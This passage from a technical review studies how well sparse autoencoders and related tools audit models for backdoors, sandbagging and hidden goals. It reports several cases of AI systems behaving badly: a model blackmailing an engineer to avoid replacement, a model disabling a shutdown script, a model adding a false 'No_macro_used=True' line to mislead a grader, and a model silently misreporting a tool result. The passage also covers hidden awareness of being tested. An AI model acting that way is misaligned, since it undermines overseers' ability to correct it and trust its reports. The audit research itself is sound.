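The first test also deletes the residual error, so the researchers measured the drop relative to the unedited reconstruction. They counted the drop only if the model still switched at least half the time with that reconstruction.

These are the results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the model with 8 billion parameters:

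| SAE design | Share of SAE training examples with the trigger | Best F1 | Median F1 | Switches to French after adding a latent | Drop in switching after removing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | 0.02% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2% | 6 points |

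The figures in a row can come from different training runs. In the last row, Matryoshka SAEs had latents that detected the trigger perfectly, but adding or removing latents had little effect. Latents from SAEs on the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks also often detected the trigger reliably but rarely controlled the response.

German was also easier to detect than to control. With 0.02% of triggered examples, the best JumpReLU latent had an F1 of 0.95 for the German trigger, but adding a latent made the model switch only 7% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because less than 1% of Gaperon's training data was in German.

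An auditor who only wants to know whether an input contains a trigger could use any of the good detectors. Removing the backdoor requires a latent on the causal path, and a high F1 score doesn't show which latents are on it.

In the two JumpReLU rows, the median F1 rose from 0.32 to 1.00 when the share of triggered examples in the SAE's training data rose from 0.02% to 1%. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it to that data. As in the hidden-objective audit, the SAE was most reliable when its training data already contained plenty of what the auditor wanted to find.

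Earlier researchers had traced the French trigger's signal through the model and found that it travels along directions that ordinary language probes miss. The latents did detect it. But those probes were trained to identify languages, and a probe trained on the trigger itself might have done just as well, so the result doesn't show that latents are better than probes in general. The latents could still have an advantage in practice, because an auditor has no labels for an unknown trigger and so couldn't train a probe on it.

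### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked for backdoor latents by comparing four conditions: a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger in its input. In each condition, they computed g, the model's score for the answer that the backdoor favours minus its score for the original answer. The effect that appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger is

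I = (g(poisoned, trigger) − g(poisoned, no trigger)) − (g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger))

In one example, the backdoor raised g by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so the interaction between them, I, was 18.2.

The researchers then ranked latents by how much they changed this score and sorted the highest-ranked ones by when they fired. The table gives the average values of four latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B:

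| Type of latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An auditor would probably notice only some of these latents. The interaction latent is nearly inactive until the trigger appears, so an auditor using ordinary text would have no reason to examine it. The suppressed latent stops firing when the backdoor is active, so a search for latents that fire on the trigger would miss it. The mixed latent also fires on ordinary inputs, so its usual meaning could hide its role in the backdoor. The weight-modified latent differs even without the trigger, but an auditor would need to compare it with a clean model to see the difference.

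For each of six backdoors, between 10 and 35 of the 60 highest-ranked latents were of the interaction type. A search for latents that respond only to the trigger would therefore have found much of some backdoors but little of others.

Holding the suspicious latents at reference values reduced the backdoor's success rate to 15.4% or less in most settings and largely preserved normal performance. These latents therefore affect the response. Zeng and colleagues had chosen them for their contribution to the output. In Gaperon, the latents with the highest F1 often had no effect on the response.

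The SAE in this example came from Gemma Scope, so it was not trained on the poisoned model. It still had latents that responded strongly to the backdoor, whereas the general SAE in the hidden-objective audit had no latent for reward-model bias. This may be because the backdoor only has to select an answer the original model could already give, so the SAE may already have had latents for the concepts involved. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differ in their models, SAEs and search methods. Zeng and colleagues also had the trigger and a clean model, while the auditor of the hidden-objective model had no equivalent.

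### Image models after concept erasure

Researchers can also remove something from a model and check whether SAE latents reveal traces of it. Concept erasure, for example, edits an image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen subject or style. Researchers know that the original model draws the concept on request and the edited one doesn't, but the images alone don't show whether the edit removed the concept from the model's internal representations.

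Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the concept, for example with a cat in one and a dog in the other.
2. Train a TopK SAE on the original model's activations, and use it to encode both models.
3. Select a few dozen latents that respond to the concept in the original model but respond less in the edited one.
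4. Add those latents' original responses to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, leaving the residual in place.
5. Repeat the test with randomly chosen latents and the same set of values.

An automatic detector then judged whether the concept had returned. These are averages over the erasure methods tested for each concept:

| Concepts | Images with the concept, selected latents | Images with the concept, random latents |
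|---|---|---|
| Cat, bicycle, truck, fire hydrant | 73% | 4% |
| Nudity | 66% | 2% |
| Seurat's style | 80% | 3% |
| Van Gogh's, Monet's and Kirchner's styles | 4% | 0% |
| Pikachu, Spider-Man, stormtroopers, the ASICS logo | 21% | 1% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the latents, and these results use whichever did better on the test images. But that choice can't explain the difference between 73% and 4%. In addition, some images contained only a texture or part of the concept.

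The rates for three of the painters may be low because the edit removed those styles more completely, because each style is spread over more latents than the test used, or because the SAE never learned the styles. The detector also contributes to the low rates, since it recognised Monet's style in only 47% of images from the original model.

A dense direction helps to separate these explanations. It is the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the concept, computed without the SAE. If adding it restores a style that the latents could not, the edited model can still draw the style, and the failure came from the selected latents or the SAE.

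A successful recovery is also hard to interpret, because the added values come from the original model. The edited model may still have represented the concept, or the latents may have supplied enough information for the model to draw it again. Shi, Wei and colleagues therefore say their test measures how the edited model responds to a supplied direction. Reconstruction quality seemed to have little effect on recovery. In one case, they degraded the SAE until its explained variance fell from 78% to 47%, and the concept returned just as often.

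### False alarms and blinding

The hidden-objective audit had a single target, which did have a hidden goal, so its win rates don't show how often the same auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. The researchers could prove which models did it because a password restored those models' full performance.

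One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three performed normally, but the team could give any of the five odd, harmless habits that might arouse suspicion. To win, a second team had to rate each sandbagging model at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and each harmless model no more than 50% likely, and give understandable evidence for every accusation.

After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. Linear probes for deception flagged the sandbagging model the auditors missed, but they also gave false positives, which made their results hard to trust. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models on correct answers, and they classified two of the five correctly.

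The researchers did not use SAEs during the game because training one for every model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when everyone knew the answers, they examined the two sandbagging models with a public SAE that the company Goodfire had trained for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which both derive.

Several of the most active latents looked suspicious because their automatic descriptions mentioned programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such latents appeared more often in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama. In one sandbagging model, another latent, described as "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active on tests than on ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active latents, so an auditor might have missed it, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

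Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could also have suspected the original Llama of sandbagging. Its most active latent on the tests was labelled as being about refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. The team remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

The SAE analysis did not include the game's three harmless models, so its false-positive rate is unknown. Testing them would not have been enough to show that the rate is low, because a method that wrongly flags 63% of harmless models would still raise no false alarms on three of them 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, auditors would have to test 59 harmless models without a false alarm.

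The lack of blinding also makes the result harder to trust. An SAE for a large model has thousands of latents, and a description such as "hedging" can seem relevant to many kinds of misconduct. Someone who already knows that a model is sandbagging will tend to pick the latents that fit. A fairer test would give auditors both sandbagging and harmless models, and require them to state what counts as evidence before they learn which is which.

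Automated auditors can also learn to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for uncovering worrying behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included targets with no planted behaviour. When those targets made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%, and its audits became better than those of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

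## What a coverage gap means for a safety audit

An auditor who reports that a latent fired and affected the model's answer is making a presence claim, which false alarms can weaken. The claim can be true even if the SAE misses most of what the model represents, because it concerns only that latent. An auditor who reports that no deception latent fired, and concludes that the model was not deceiving anyone, is making an absence claim, which is unreliable if the SAE or the auditor could easily have missed something relevant.

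### Presence claims need precision and a causal test

To support a presence claim, an auditor needs a latent that rarely fires without the property it's meant to track, and evidence that the model uses that latent. High precision alone isn't enough, because some latents that detected Gaperon's trigger perfectly had almost no effect on the response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a well-supported presence claim from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

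The researchers first read the activations with an NLA, whose explanations suggested that Opus had already calculated 491 and was relying on that stored answer. They then checked this with a quite different method, an attribution graph, which estimates how much SAE latents affect a particular output. The graph supported the same conclusion. Latents for numbers ending in 91 had fired on the original problem, before the tool ran, and the stored answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

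The researchers also concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user, because the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer. The evidence for the absence of a plan is weaker, because the inference is valid only if the NLA's explanations would have included a plan that was present in the earlier activations. The attribution graph doesn't test whether they would have.

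### What a clean search is worth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that auditors see a 10% chance that a model has some bad property, such as a hidden goal. They search for it and find nothing. If the search never raises a false alarm and misses a share m of models with the property, the probability that this model has it is now

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

If a method finds half of such properties (m = 0.5), a clean search lowers the probability from 10% to about 5.3%, compared with about 0.6% if the method finds 95% of them (m = 0.05).

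Real methods also raise false alarms. The next table keeps the 10% starting point and adds two invented false-alarm rates:

| Share of bad models detected | Share of harmless models flagged | Chance of the property after an alarm | Chance after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% strengthens a claim that something is present more than raising the detection rate from 50% to 95% does. The strength of a claim that something is absent depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

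The SAE's completeness is only one factor in that detection rate. The audit's inputs have to elicit the property, the activations that the auditors examine have to carry it, the latents have to encode it, and the auditors have to recognise the right latents. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole search succeeds 41% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the property from 10% to only 6.2%. A perfect SAE would raise the success rate to 51% and lower the remaining probability to 5.1%, so an audit with these weaknesses would gain little from a better SAE alone.

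Repeating a search can find concepts that were missed by chance, but not concepts that the method can never detect. Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in July 2025. In his introduction, Wiblin suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. Suppose this means that a tenth of concepts are never detectable and each of the rest is missed at random a tenth of the time. The chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept is then 81% in one search and almost 90% over three, and further searches can't raise it above 90%. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying in the same interview that he saw no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability.

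Adding a second method to an audit helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad property, and each method finds half of all such properties. If the methods miss properties independently, together they miss a quarter, and a clean result from both lowers the chance to 2.7%. If they miss the same properties, the chance is 5.3%, the same as after a clean result from one method. SAEs and linear probes could easily miss some of the same properties, because both may miss information that the activation doesn't store linearly.

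### How much planted tests can establish

Auditors can estimate a method's detection rate only on models whose properties they know. Suppose a method finds all 20 of 20 planted properties. With a miss rate of m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)²⁰, which is 5% when m is about 14%. Auditors can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 14%. With a miss rate of 14%, a search that finds nothing would lower the illustrative 10% probability that the property is present to 1.5%.

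One miss in the 20 tests would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 22%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 tests with no misses.

Even these limits assume that the planted properties are a random sample of the properties auditors worry about. Testing a method on twenty backdoors that differ only in their trigger phrase shows little about whether it can find hidden goals. Suppose the planted tests resemble 60% of the harmful properties a model could have, and the method finds 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is then 65%. If a search finds nothing, the probability that the model has a harmful property is 3.7%, compared with the 0.6% that the planted tests would suggest. About nine tenths of the misses are properties that no test resembled.

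### From planted properties to real ones

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team doubt that results on planted behaviours generalise, because deliberately constructed models are so artificial that researchers may be studying their quirks. They give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so would do very well on a test full of them but fail on strategic deception. They still recommend auditing games for testing SAEs, so their objection is to relying on planted tests without asking how those tests differ from the real problem.

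One likely difference between planted behaviours and real misalignment is how rare the relevant training data is. Researchers usually train a model on enough examples of a planted behaviour to make sure the model learns it. In a real model, as Anthropic points out, the data responsible for misalignment might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. SAEs often missed rare features even in artificial data. A method's score on frequent, well-learned behaviours therefore probably overestimates how well it would work in a real audit.

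Abstract properties are also harder for SAEs to capture than concrete ones. The SAE in the hidden-objective audit had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs capture concepts that appear often and directly in their training text, and may miss ideas that a model pieces together from many documents. A hidden goal is more abstract than a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, so success at finding triggers shouldn't make auditors much more confident that they can find hidden goals.

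The SAE's training data can make a planted test unrealistically easy, as it did when researchers trained an SAE on the hidden-objective model's incriminating documents. A fair test must train the SAE only on data that an auditor of a real model would have.

Fine-tuning may also create a representation that ordinary training would not. A short burst of training on one behaviour could give it an unusually strong direction, which would be easy to find. It could also produce a collection of shallow habits with no shared goal for the SAE to find. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had already acquired during pretraining in the models they studied, so planted behaviours draw partly on what a model has already learned. But a goal that developed over months of ordinary training could still use different neurons.

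Most of these differences make planted properties easier to find than real ones. The exception is that researchers often train model organisms to hide what they are doing, which a real model might not do. On balance, if a sparse autoencoder misses a planted property that the activation demonstrably carries, that is strong evidence against trusting a search that finds no sign of rarer or more abstract properties. Finding the planted property is weaker evidence that such a search can be trusted.

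### Which gaps harm which audits

A gap that ruins one kind of audit may not matter in another:

| Gap | Audit it harms most | Audit it harms less |
|---|---|---|
| The latents carry no information about the property | Any absence claim based on latents | Detection by a labelled probe on the activation |
| A latent misses some cases, as in absorption | Monitoring that has to catch every case | An investigation that needs to see the property only once |
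| The property is spread over many latents | Browsing latents without labels | Detection by a labelled probe on all the latents |
| The latent has a wrong description | Searching by description | Monitoring with a latent that someone has already tested |
| The latent detects the property but doesn't control it | Explaining or removing a behaviour | Flagging inputs for review |
| The latent also fires on harmless inputs | Monitoring for rare behaviours | Discovery, if someone checks every lead |

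Suppose a latent that detects attempts to hide an action misses a fifth of them. An investigator who reads 100 transcripts containing such attempts will almost certainly see it fire, but a monitor that relies on the latent to stop every attempt would let a fifth through. If absorption causes the misses, they will be concentrated in contexts that have a more specific latent, so the monitor could miss every attempt of one kind, however often the model repeated it.

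### The case for better SAEs

The simplest response to these gaps is to improve SAEs. An SAE needs no labels, and it takes so little compute that an auditor could run it on every token of a long transcript. Because its encoder is so simple, it is also less able than a language model to describe things that the activation doesn't contain. Better designs have fixed some known faults; Matryoshka SAEs, for example, removed most of the absorption. Researchers are still developing new designs, such as the turn-averaged SAEs that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced.

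It is hard to know whether a new SAE design makes an audit more reliable. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and regret measuring their progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They could not say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would let them do. They would now judge SAE research by tasks such as auditing games.

### Using SAEs for discovery

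The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset to study it instead. Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction between known and unknown concepts, and they list auditing among the uses of discovery. Auditors who work this way get hypotheses from the SAE and test them with other methods. A gap may then make them miss a useful lead, but it misleads them only if they treat an unsuccessful search as reassurance.

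Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this procedure with an NLA when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description, and by then their conclusion no longer depended much on the NLA being accurate.

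Even with such confirmation, auditors who want to claim that something is absent need to know how often the tool fails to suggest the right hypothesis.

### Probes and steering for named concerns

Auditors can often do without an SAE if they can name the property they are looking for. DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction for this evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda used the case in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for trying simple methods first. SAEs did no better than this direction, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

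The 0% result was also a false claim of absence, based on behaviour alone. The team could correct it because they already suspected evaluation awareness and could build contrasting examples of it. Simple methods help much less with a problem nobody has thought of, and even for some known problems, such as genuine strategic deception, labelled examples are hard to obtain.

### Reading the model's own neurons

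Neurons need no training data. They also leave no residual error, because the output of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus at most a constant. Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Recent work suggests that this objection was too strong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the activation as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the subject is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the writer of a Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

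*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised Qwen's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal companion essay by Cammarata, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and 2 to 4% are not yet understood, counting strong positive and negative activations separately.

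These figures measure how readable the units are, not how often an auditor would find a particular property. Shone and Dunlap confirm that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, so an auditor may have to combine many readable contributions to see it. A 2.9% increase in average loss could also include the complete disappearance of a rare behaviour. And random text is an easy comparison, since a monitor has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

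The neuron results give auditors one more reason to distrust clean results on behavioural tests. When Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Natural-language readouts

An NLA can express ideas for which an SAE has no single latent, and it may be able to read information that the activation stores nonlinearly. It was also the only tool that let agents find the hidden objective at a useful rate without training data. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that an NLA can invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points. They trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims, and they check important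 findings by other means.

The computation required is a more serious obstacle to claiming that something is absent. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts in full, and they usually read only part of a transcript.

In one test, Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus openly stated it. The researchers had checked only 50 randomly chosen tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If 1% of a response's tokens revealed the suspicion, a sample of 50 would miss all of them 61% of the time. Sampling was only part of the problem, because even the explanations for tokens next to the open statement showed no sign of the suspicion. The absence of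 a topic from an NLA's explanations is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't thinking about it.

Readouts that need less compute may let an audit cover more tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to translate activations into words. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Like any list of words, its output may still be hard to interpret when the important idea is a relation between several concepts.

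### What the laboratories do now

In December 2025, DeepMind said it was giving SAE research a lower priority and recommended starting with the easiest method that might work, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning. Its researchers had already used this approach to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

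This approach works less well when models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, according to its system card, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave this problem as one reason for a change of direction at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to aim to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations directly and investigating the causes of real incidents.

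So neither laboratory is counting on having a complete description of a model soon. But if a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will depend more on tools that examine its internals, and gaps in those tools will matter more.

In Anthropic's recent audits, SAEs have been one tool among several. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA helped explain a case in which the model used a macro after being told not to, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead the task's grader.

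Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, and plan to include such checks in future audits. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The researchers recommend using these rates only to compare one situation with another, because they can't check the rates against what the model believed. A rate near zero would therefore not establish that a model believed a test was real use.
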